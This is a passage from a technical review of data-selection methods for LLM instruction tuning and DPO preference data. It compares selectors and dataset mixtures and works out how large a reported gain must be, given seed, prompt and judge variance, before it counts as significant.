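LESS worked best on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ worked best on GSM8K. On HumanEval, random selection was about as good as RDS+. LESS was the only representation for which closeness to the query set reliably predicted the loss on that set. Nayak and colleagues sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the query set and trained on 500 examples from each. The loss rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest with LESS, but showed little pattern with RDS+ and GTR, where the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss. A low loss didn't guarantee good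 answers, however, as the nearest GTR band beat the nearest LESS band on four of the five tasks despite a much higher loss.

This seems to contradict Ivison and colleagues, who found RDS+ better than LESS on the same kind of pool. Most of RDS+'s 2.2-point lead in their study comes from HumanEval, where LESS scored 19.6 and RDS+ 31.8 in single runs on 148 problems. Without HumanEval, the lead is about half a point. Both studies found LESS clearly better on TyDiQA.

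The two studies' results agree more closely on the selection algorithm. The worst algorithm in *A Critical Look* keeps the candidates with the highest similarity to any query example, so a few query examples can determine most of the subset. Turn-taking did best with small subsets, while algorithms based on optimal transport did better with larger ones. These algorithms treat selection as moving weight from the query examples to nearby candidates over the shortest total distance.

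The advantage over random selection usually shrank as the subsets grew. With eight query examples for GSM8K, a selector must find about 60 matches per query to fill a subset of 500, and 1,250 to fill a subset of 10,000, so the later picks are bound to be less similar to the queries. Nayak and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the advantage. Its main shrinking term is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the subset size and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. With their 8,192 dimensions, this term falls by less than 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples, so it explains little of the decline they observed. The data may effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, however, in which case the term would fall more.

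Ivison and colleagues found a clear advantage at 326,000 examples, but their pool was 29 times as large, so the two results are compatible. Each subset was about 5 or 6% of its pool (10,000 of 200,000 and 326,000 of 5.8 million). The number of good matches left in the pool probably matters more than the size of the subset.

However, the rankings changed with the pool. On Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and GTR matched or beat LESS on BBH, GSM8K and HumanEval, and no algorithm was consistently best. Nayak and colleagues also tested the models before any fine-tuning, a baseline that selection papers often omit. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored higher before fine-tuning than after training on any of the selected subsets, so beating random selection there would only mean lowering the score by less.

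### A known target or general quality

RDS+ and LESS select examples that resemble a known task. IFD and the perplexity rules, which are meant to find examples that are useful in general, did worse than random selection here, as did most selectors in the earlier retests. Resemblance to a task is apparently easier to measure than general usefulness.

In the seven-task experiment, the query examples for RDS+ came from the same seven benchmarks it was tested on. It was selecting for known targets, so the experiment doesn't show that RDS+ can select for general quality. The multi-task experiment in *A Critical Look* also used examples from the test tasks, and its results were much the same as those from selecting for each task separately.

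Ivison and colleagues ran a better test, taking the query examples from Arena-Hard or WildChat conversations instead. The "other five" column averages their scores on every benchmark except AlpacaEval and GSM8K.

| Pool and selection | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | Other five | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, balanced random | 43.2 | 21.8 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
| Tülu 2, RDS+ with examples of the seven tasks | 45.6 | 35.2 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
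| Tülu 2, RDS+ with WildChat | 39.3 | 24.8 | 54.0 | 47.8 |
| Tülu 2, RDS+ with Arena-Hard | 59.4 | 36.2 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| Tülu 3, balanced random | 72.4 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3, RDS+ with examples of the seven tasks | 80.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| Tülu 3, RDS+ with Arena-Hard | 84.5 | 78.7 | 61.6 | 67.3 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude from the Tülu 2 average of 50.4 that a high-quality query set produces data that generalize well to unseen tasks. This conclusion is contradicted by their Tülu 3 results, where the Arena-Hard subset scored 7.4 points below balanced random selection and got 66.3 instead of 87.4 on SQuAD. Even on Tülu 2, the subset gained on chat and math but lost about 2 points on the other five tasks. RDS+ seems to have selected for the technical chat that makes up most of Arena-Hard.

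A second bound in *A Critical Look* helps to explain this. In simplified form, it is

$$L_T \le W(S,Q) + W(Q,T) + L_S + \text{other terms},$$

where $L_T$ is the loss on the test task $T$, $L_S$ is the training loss on the subset $S$, and $Q$ is the query set. $W$ measures how far one would have to move the examples in one set, on average, to turn it into the other. A selector can bring the subset closer to the query set, but it can't bring the query set closer to the test task. With Arena-Hard as the query set, that second distance is large for reading comprehension.

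### Does targeted selection carry over to preference pairs?

RDS+ would probably need changes before it could work on preference pairs. The hidden states it uses reflect a text's subject and style, which the two responses in a pair often share. Swapping the labels would also leave the average of the two responses' representations unchanged, even though training on the pair would then teach the opposite preference. LESS is a more natural starting point because it uses gradients. The DPO gradient for a pair depends on the gradient of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so swapping the labels reverses its direction.

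Zhang and colleagues have come closest to trying targeted selection with their influence scores, but the pairs that best matched the validation set were not the best to train on. They suggest that preference labels are too subjective for the validation gradient to guide selection reliably. Their practical method uses a loss-based score, a form of targeting that takes less compute. They train an auxiliary model on the validation pairs and measure how much lower its loss is on each candidate. In the gradient experiments, however, the validation pairs and the pool both came from UltraFeedback, and *Train on Validation (ToV)* found only a small gain from targeting when the validation data and the pool shared a source.

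They also conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. The value of instruction data seems to depend less on the model, since Ivison and colleagues got their best average results across eight models when they used the old Llama 2 7B to select the data.

Most other work on selecting preference pairs does not use a target task. *When Data is the Algorithm* filters for general quality. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) drops pairs whose DPO gradients point away from the average gradient of neighboring pairs. Its experiments are unusually careful, with random filtering as a control and five matched seeds, but a pair that agrees with its neighbors is not necessarily useful for a chosen task. *ProDS* (2025) instead uses preference pairs to select instruction data, building the pairs from right and wrong answers to the target task.

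None of these experiments tests searching a large mixed pool for preference pairs similar to a few from a specific use, such as medical advice. Pool size could be an obstacle, because UltraFeedback is less than a third the size of the smaller pool on which RDS+ had its more modest lead.

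## Comparing and curating whole preference datasets under one training recipe

Combining preference datasets would give selectors a larger pool, but it isn't obvious which datasets to include. *When Data is the Algorithm*, presented at ICLR 2026, trained the same models on each of five open datasets with the same settings, then built a mixture that beat the best single dataset by 1 to 2.5 points. A NeurIPS 2025 study kept the training recipe fixed while varying the responses in the pairs, and found that good chosen responses mattered much more than bad rejected ones. Part of the gains from large-margin selectors may therefore come from the good chosen responses they happen to keep.

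### Five datasets, one recipe

TuluDPO, the largest of the five, combines more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback. ORPO is a smaller mixture of high-scoring pairs. HelpSteer contains responses rated by people, and Code-Preference-Pairs pairs working code with copies that have deliberately inserted bugs.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B the same instruction tuning, then one epoch of DPO on each dataset. The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math, coding and instruction following. All 14 have checkable answers, so a judge's bias toward long responses can't affect the scores.

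| Training data | Pairs (approximate) | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0 | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| HelpSteer | 11,000 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |

TuluDPO also came first on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The order of ORPO and UltraFeedback on those six is unclear because their scores are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed tables.

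A shared recipe avoids the problem that weakened the Selective DPO comparison, where the baseline came from another laboratory. Here each dataset is used to train the same starting model, and the resulting models take the same tests. But the amount of training still varies with dataset size. At a batch size of 128, one epoch makes about 2,130 updates on TuluDPO and about 80 on HelpSteer (calculated from the dataset sizes). The ranking may therefore reflect size as much as quality. ORPO has a sixth as many pairs as TuluDPO, yet it produced about half of TuluDPO's gain on Llama and two thirds on Qwen. Comparing equal-sized samples would test more fairly which pairs are better.

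The settings may also suit TuluDPO. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers took both the settings and the instruction data from Tülu 3, the project that created TuluDPO. For the other six models, they used settings from each model's own developers, so this probably doesn't fully explain TuluDPO's lead, but nobody tuned the settings for each dataset.

Results from a comparison that uses only DPO may not hold for other training losses either. When Melikidze and colleagues trained on random pairs, the average gain on their four benchmarks was 0.046 with DPO, 0.123 with IPO and 0.166 with SimPO. Random pairs with SimPO thus gained more than any of their pairing rules described earlier did with DPO.

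### Building UltraMix

To build their mixture, UltraMix, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label every prompt by task, difficulty and quality. A reward model called FsfairX scored both responses. They then selected pairs in four steps:

1. Keep pairs with a good or excellent prompt that is not "very easy", if FsfairX scores the chosen response above the rejected one.
2. Within each dataset, drop the quarter of these pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. For the code dataset, drop the lowest 80%.
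3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 pairs to strengthen math and code, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs.

The final 190,000 pairs are 30% fewer than TuluDPO contains. The next table compares UltraMix with simpler filters.

| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, complete | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO without pairs whose labels FsfairX disputes | 54.94 | 60.48 |
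| Five datasets, reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000) | 56.04 | 62.05 |

UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 2.1 points on Llama, 2.5 on Qwen and 1.1 to 1.9 on the other six models. The paper reports no repeat runs or error bars, but a lucky seed is unlikely to explain a lead on all eight models.

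Tuning to the benchmarks is a more serious concern. The researchers added the last 20,000 pairs after seeing that the first version did poorly on coding and instruction following, then reported results on the same benchmarks. Averaged over the eight models, the first version led TuluDPO by only 0.2 points and the final version by 1.6 (calculated from the published averages). Testing more models doesn't address this concern, because the benchmarks stayed the same.

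The revision also seems to have changed more than the researchers describe. They report adding only 20,000 pairs in total, but according to the published shares, the number of TuluDPO pairs grew from about 116,000 to 154,000. The researchers must have dropped pairs from other datasets, perhaps while removing duplicates again.

UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which Llama gained most from UltraMix (6.5 points over TuluDPO). Without TruthfulQA, UltraMix's average lead over TuluDPO on Llama would still be 1.7 points, so overlap with the benchmark, if any, can't explain most of the lead.

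The study has no random mixture of the same size, so UltraMix's gain over one is unknown. The closest substitute is TuluDPO without its disputed pairs. Removing them with a single filter gave between a third and a half of UltraMix's lead, and the same filter added 0.5 to 1.5 points when applied to each of the five datasets separately. But when the researchers used only this reward filter on the five datasets together, the result was worse than unfiltered TuluDPO, so the proportions of the mixture evidently matter. A random draw with the same shares of sources and tasks as UltraMix would show how much the filters add.

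The researchers also compared label filtering with margin-based selection on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. Keeping the 40% of pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered the average by 1.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen. Removing only the disputed pairs raised it by 0.7 and 0.4 points, respectively. The two subsets differed in size, but the result suggests that discarding correctly ordered pairs can reduce performance.

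A shared training recipe can't correct for a reward model's biases if the same model filters the data and scores the finished models. UltraMix's benchmark scores avoid this problem. But its evidence that many labels are wrong comes from FsfairX, a reward model whose training data included UltraFeedback, so FsfairX's scores for that dataset are not fully independent.

### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones?

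Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked which half of a preference pair does more of the work. They assume that a dataset's chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and its rejected responses, independently, from $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

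Training raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. If the rejected responses come from the starting model and beta is 1, the formula for the trained model reduces to $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses, so the model learns to imitate them. They add that making bad responses worse changes the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities mostly for responses that are rare among the chosen anyway.

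But the formula treats the two distributions symmetrically, and the limit disappears at the usual values of beta. Suppose good answers make up 60% of the chosen responses, 40% of the rejected ones and half of the starting model's output. The trained model then gives good answers 69% of the time with beta at 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with beta at 0.1, compared with 60% for the chosen responses. The case for chosen quality therefore depends on experiments.

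Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and 4,603 Open Assistant 2 prompts, then used a Skywork reward model to rank each prompt's responses from best to worst. They trained the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B on different pairings of these responses, always for two epochs with beta at 0.1. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds.

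| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

Varying only the responses is a cleaner use of a shared recipe than comparing whole datasets, because the prompts and the number of updates stay fixed. On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9, even though the reward model's scores changed more for the rejected responses (5.3 points) than for the chosen ones (4.0).

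Improving the chosen response also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected one, so a second experiment separated the two effects. With the average gap held at about 3.5 reward points, better chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0. With the gap at about 1.4, they raised it from 21.3 to 28.4. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap raised the win rate by only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Training on pairs with a small gap and good chosen responses gave a higher win rate (28.4) than training on pairs with a large gap and worse chosen responses (24.3). This could help explain the dispute over easy and hard pairs, since a small gap can mean two good responses or two bad ones.

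The rejected responses added little to the AlpacaEval 2 score. Supervised training on only the best UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8, close to the 36.5 from DPO on the best and worst responses.

These effects are largest on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. In the second experiment, improving the responses while holding the gap fixed added only 0.7 to 3.1 points on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K. Quality was defined by the Skywork reward model throughout, so part of the AlpacaEval 2 gain could arise because that model and the GPT-4 judge favor similar responses. One result supports using the reward model. Pan and colleagues took 10,000 prompts on which it and an LLM judge ranked the responses differently, and training on the reward model's choices gave better results.

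### Evidence that the contrast matters

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) provides the best counterexample to the idea that the quality of the chosen responses limits what a model can gain. It used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues but took the chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The trained model averaged 0.4 points above the official Tülu 3 DPO model, which was trained on much better chosen responses. Tülu's GSM8K score also rose by 5.5 points when the chosen responses came from a small Llama model that is weaker than Tülu on that benchmark. Evidently a model can learn from the difference between two mediocre answers. The two studies may be compatible if copying good answers mainly improves chat style, while learning from the difference between answers improves other skills.

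Xiao and colleagues also disagree that rejected responses matter little. They found it critical to pick a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average reward for its prompt. Pan and colleagues may not have tested rejected responses with rewards that low. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five responses averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

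The source of a response also matters. When Pan and colleagues mixed in the starting model's own responses for 10% of the prompts, the UltraFeedback score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger gain than from any change in the gap alone. They describe these as rejected responses, but their algorithm also allows one of them to replace the chosen response if it scores higher, so improvements in the chosen responses may have contributed.

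### Does chosen quality explain the gains from large margins?

A margin can be wide because the chosen response is very good or because the rejected one is very bad. If the two scores vary equally, half of any extra margin comes, on average, from a better chosen response. If margins also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.5 reward points, the chosen responses in the tenth of pairs with the widest margins would score about 3 reward points above the pool's average. When Pan and colleagues improved chosen responses by 2 to 3 reward points, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 7 to 9 points. BeeS beat a random tenth of the pairs by roughly 4.5 to 10.5 points, so better chosen responses could account for much of its gain.

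This estimate is rough, because Pan and colleagues compared responses to the same prompts, while a selector also changes which prompts are included. Reward models learn from differences between responses to one prompt, so a high score may reflect the prompt more than the answer. Implicit margins also worked well on UltraFeedback, although they do not necessarily track quality. The quality of the chosen responses probably explains part of the gain from explicit margins, but how much is unknown.

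To test whether wide margins explain BeeS's lead over random selection, researchers could keep its selected prompts and chosen responses and change only the rejected ones. UltraFeedback originally had four responses per prompt, so they could take the tenth that BeeS selects and swap in better rejected responses until the average margin matches the full pool's. They would then train on this subset, the original selection and a random tenth with the same settings. If the modified subset kept most of the lead over random, the prompts and chosen responses would explain the lead, and if it lost the lead, the wide margins would. Another subset, with the same prompts and margins but weaker chosen responses, would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the chosen responses.

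## Random seeds, subset draws and judges: how large a gain must be

Most reported gains from preference selection are between 1 and 10 points, and many come from a single training run per method. But two runs of the same method can differ by several points. If AlpacaEval 2 scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is near the upper end of what researchers have measured, a gain between two single runs must exceed about 4 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, BeeS beats random selection, but its lead over the full set is convincing mainly as an average over several models. The gains that Qi and colleagues report from hard pairs are too small to distinguish from chance.

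### Where the variation comes from

Even if a selector has no effect, five things can produce a difference between its score and that of a random baseline:

- The training seed changes the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added weights.
- The random subset is one draw out of many, and some draws are better than others.
- The model samples its answers (decoding), so it may answer the same prompt differently next time.
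- The benchmark has a limited number of prompts, and another 805 would give another score.
- The judge may give a different verdict when it sees the same answers again, and another judge may apply different criteria.

Suppose the selector always picks the same subset. A researcher trains $R$ models per side, uses $D$ random subsets for the baseline, and samples $K$ answers from each model to each of $n$ prompts. The variance of the measured difference is then roughly

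$$\text{Var}(\hat d) \approx \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{nKR} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{D}.$$

$\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the methods varies from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance from both decoding and the judge's inconsistency. The first two terms follow Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and the other two extend the formula to training. The square root of the total is the standard error of the difference.

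Adding seeds doesn't change the first and last terms of the formula, so three runs on one random subset can't show how much the result depends on which subset was drawn. The formula leaves out a judge's consistent bias, because repetition doesn't average it out. The only way to detect that bias is to use another judge.

Few papers report the variation from subset draws and from training seeds separately. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) does so for pretraining. The same format would suit post-training, though the numbers may not carry over. For random subsets of one web corpus, the larger model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across three draws and 0.09 across three training seeds, so repeating only the training would have missed most of the variation. For the smaller model, the standard deviation was larger across seeds (0.41)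 than across draws (0.26).

### The error from a limited number of prompts

If every answer counts as a win or a loss, a win rate $p$ over $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a 20% win rate on 805 prompts, that is 1.4 points. If two models' results are independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

A gap must exceed 3.9 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level, meaning two equally good models would show a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

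Independence is too pessimistic here, because both models answer the same prompts and tend to find the same ones easy. Miller recommends computing the difference prompt by prompt, which gives

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. In the example, each model wins on 161 prompts. If they share 97 of those wins, instead of the 32 expected by chance, $\rho$ is 0.5. The standard error falls to 1.4 points and the threshold to 2.8. Pairing then saves as much as doubling the number of prompts would.

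A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model's score, as in this example. But the benchmarks in that study all have correct answers, so applying the finding to win rates is an extrapolation. AlpacaEval 2 also records probabilities instead of wins and losses, which usually makes the error in the raw win rate somewhat smaller.

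A paired comparison requires both models' scores on each prompt. When a paper takes its baseline from another paper's table, as Gao and colleagues did, readers have only the totals and can't check the paired error.

Sampling several answers per prompt also reduces the error and needs no extra training. Wang found that random variation in the answers usually contributes more to the error than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval's 164 problems, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute, because it changes the behavior under test and, as Miller shows, can increase the variation between questions.

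Randomness in decoding alone can change scores substantially on some tests. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled answers from the same DPO models with five decoding seeds, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 points across math benchmarks. The judge also adds noise. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that one model often received different scores on the same item of MT-Bench, a small set of conversations.

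Published error bars may omit some of this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the gain must be twice as large as the stated threshold.

### The error from training seeds

Now suppose that scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that a researcher trains three models per side. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

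$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{3} + \frac{1.5^2}{3}} \approx 1.22 \text{ points}.$$

With only six runs, the estimate of the spread is uncertain, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78 (from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom). The gain must therefore exceed 2.78 × 1.22, or about 3.4 points. The table gives the threshold for other spreads and numbers of runs. The first row uses 1.96, which assumes the spread is known from elsewhere, because it can't be estimated from a single run.

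| Runs per side | Spread 0.7 | Spread 1.5 | Spread 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

These thresholds assume that the runs are independent, that scores are roughly normally distributed with the same spread on both sides, and that the researcher planned a single comparison in advance. They also apply only to the benchmark's own prompts. To generalize to similar prompts, one has to add the prompt error. With a paired error of 1.4 points, the threshold for three runs per side rises from 3.4 to a little under 4, and for single runs from 4.2 to about 5. (Both are slight overestimates, because the seed spread already includes some decoding noise.)

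A true gain exactly at the threshold will reach significance only about half the time. With a spread of 1.5, detecting a 3-point gain 90% of the time requires at least six runs on each side of the comparison.

Using the same seeds for both methods can make the measured gain vary less than the scores themselves. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods this way. Each method's average score varied by about half a point between seeds, but the gains on a 1.5-billion-parameter model were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Sharing seeds probably helps less in data selection, where the two sides train on different examples and a shared seed doesn't give them the same sequence.

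### How large the spread is in practice

On AlpacaEval 2, the standard deviation across seeds seems to be around 1 point. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with three seeds per method. The standard deviation for SimPO was 1.4 points on both the length-controlled and raw win rates. For the paper's own method, it was 0.7 (length-controlled) and 0.5 (raw). *WPO* reported 0.7 and 1.0 for DPO.

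Other tests found a wider range of spreads between runs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 points for DPO over three seeds, while *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found 2.3 points on GSM8K for a 1.5-billion-parameter model over five seeds. In the online DPO runs by Oh and colleagues, the spread ranged from a fraction of a point to more than 30 points.

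Supervised fine-tuning can also be unstable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances of 12 to 18 on its three least stable language tasks, or standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4. In the run that scored 68.7, the model failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time. Such occasional failures violate the assumption that scores are normally distributed, and a researcher who trains only once may not notice one.

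Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tested data selection directly, comparing the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning to a random subset of the same size. The selected subset scored 69.5 and the random one 69.0, and they conclude that selection "does nothing". With one run per subset and a spread of 4.4 points, the 95% interval around that half-point difference extends about 12 points in each direction. The result doesn't support the selector, but it doesn't rule out a useful gain.

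Three seeds are also too few to measure the spread well. With three seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos's results give a 95% interval for the true standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026), an image recognition study, compared targeted with random training data. When the number of seeds rose from three to eight, the apparent gain halved and the measured spread increased.

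It is worth checking what a seed changes. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 12 of the 20 DPO variants ended with exactly the same loss under all five seeds, so the seeds apparently had little or no effect on their training. Results can also vary when the seed stays the same. *LODESTAR* (2026) trained a system for choosing answers twice with the same seed, and the two scores differed by 0.1 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.5.

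### A preference selector with repeated runs

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) repeated their runs in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, which makes it one of the better tests of a preference selector. They scored each of the four UltraFeedback responses to a prompt by its similarity to an answer from GPT-4o, then computed the average and variance of the four scores. They put the third of prompts with the highest variance in one group and split the rest into a high-average and a low-average group. They expected the high-average group, where each prompt had four similarly good responses, to work best.

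The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B trained on each group, with standard deviations over three seeds. The full set has about 19,600 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's on the first two benchmarks, and GPT-4o mini compared them with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval.

| Training data | MT-Bench | Evol-Instruct | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 47.1 ± 2.8 | 41.2 ± 1.3 | 13.2 ± 0.4 |
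| Low average | 44.6 ± 1.0 | 39.1 ± 1.0 | 11.9 ± 0.3 |
| High variance | 43.4 ± 0.5 | 36.6 ± 1.5 | 8.8 ± 0.2 |
| High average | 47.8 ± 1.1 | 40.9 ± 2.3 | 16.8 ± 0.9 |
| Full set | 47.6 ± 1.7 | 44.2 ± 2.1 | 18.0 ± 0.8 |

On AlpacaEval, the ranking matched the earlier single runs, and the high-average third beat the random third by 3.6 points, a significant difference by a test on these figures (p is about 0.01). On the other two benchmarks, those two thirds were within a point of each other, which could easily be chance. The high-variance third did significantly worse than the random third on both Evol-Instruct and AlpacaEval. That counts against choosing prompts whose responses differ widely in quality, and it fits Pan and colleagues' finding that good chosen responses matter most.

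The repeats don't cover every source of variation. Lee and colleagues fixed the seed for drawing subsets, so the random third is apparently a single draw. They also reported the best result reached during training, which tends to inflate every score.

Their most striking result came from SimPO, where the high-average third scored 25.2 on AlpacaEval, the full set 17.5 and the random third 4.9. They describe the three-seed experiment as a repeat of these SimPO runs, but its scores match their DPO results, so the lead over the full set seems to come from single runs. The lead over random selection is more secure. The high-average group reached 27.6 when they scored the responses with a reward model and 16.3 when they used GPT-4's ratings, while the other groups stayed below 6. But 16.3 is lower than the full set's 17.5, so whether a third of the data beats all of it depends on the scoring method.

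### How often the best of several equal methods appears to win

All these thresholds are for a single planned comparison. They don't hold when researchers pick the best of several scores, subset sizes or training settings, because the false gain grows with the number tried. The table shows how the best variant would look if none were better than the baseline, each got one run, and every run had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

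| Variants tried | Best one beats the baseline | Best one beats it by over 4.2 points | Average apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 91% | 14% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 95% | 21% | 2.8 |

The first column of percentages follows from symmetry. With five useless variants and one baseline, each of the six runs is equally likely to come first, so a variant comes first five times in six. A researcher who tries ten useless variants will nearly always have an improvement to report, and the average gain of 2.3 points is as large as some published gains. If the variants share most of their training data, their scores may be correlated, which would make the effect smaller.

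Testing on many datasets creates the same problem. If a useless selector is tested on 20 datasets, each with its own baseline, the chance of at least one significant gain is 40%. Reporting several metrics is less of a problem, because they are usually computed from the same answers. If the errors in the raw and length-controlled gains have a correlation of 0.8, quoting whichever gain is larger adds about half a point on average. This raises the headline range for BeeS.

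The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compares 19 variants against DPO, so the corrected level is 0.0026. One variant, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points on GSM8K, but with a p-value of 0.013 the gain isn't significant after correction. The paper also states that five seeds are enough to detect 1-point effects 80% of the time. With a spread like DPO's, the detectable effect would be closer to 4.6 points even without the correction, so many of the variants may have real advantages that the experiment missed.

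A cleaner solution is to make the choices on one set of runs and prompts and report results on another. *Learning Where It Matters* does this for seeds by listing its development seed separately and averaging over three new ones, with gains of 3.5, 3.5 and 2.3 points.

### Which reported gains are large enough

The next table applies the seed thresholds to the main preference-selection results, assuming a spread of 1.5 points. The gains are length-controlled except in the first and last two rows, where some or all are raw win rates.

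| Comparison | Gain | Runs per side | Threshold | Clears it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS over a random tenth, four Llama settings | 4.6 to 10.5 | 1 | 4.2 | All |
| BeeS over the full set, seven settings | 0.2 to 8.0 | 1 | 4.2 | Two of seven |
| The same seven settings, averaged | 3.5 | 7 in total | 1.6 | Yes |
| Selective DPO over borrowed DPO scores | 6.7 and 12.0 | 1 | 4.2 | Both |
| Selective DPO over DPO in *WPO*, Mistral | 6.5 | 1 against 5 | 3.2 | Yes |
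| Smallest-margin tenth over a random tenth, four datasets | 0.8 to 2.0 | 1 | 4.2 | None |
| High-average third over a random third, AlpacaEval | 3.6 | 3 | 3.4 | Yes |

Only the BeeS gains on Mistral and Qwen-2.5-7B clear the threshold individually. The average gain across all seven settings is more convincing than most of the single results because independent errors partly cancel, though the settings share the same 805 prompts. Adding the prompt error raises the single-run threshold to about 5 points, and BeeS's leads over random selection on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses (4.9 and 4.6 points) fall just short.

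None of the four datasets shows a significant lead over random selection, either at the assumed spread of 1.5 or at the smaller spreads that *WPO* found for DPO. The method may still have an effect, because reliably detecting a true gain of 1 point at a spread of 1.5 would take dozens of runs per side.

A gain that exceeds these thresholds can still have a cause other than selection. The largest BeeS gain, 8 points on Mistral, is almost twice the single-run threshold, but it is relative to a weak full-set baseline. Running more seeds would only have made the estimate of that baseline more precise.

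## Counting the cost of selection: comparisons at equal compute

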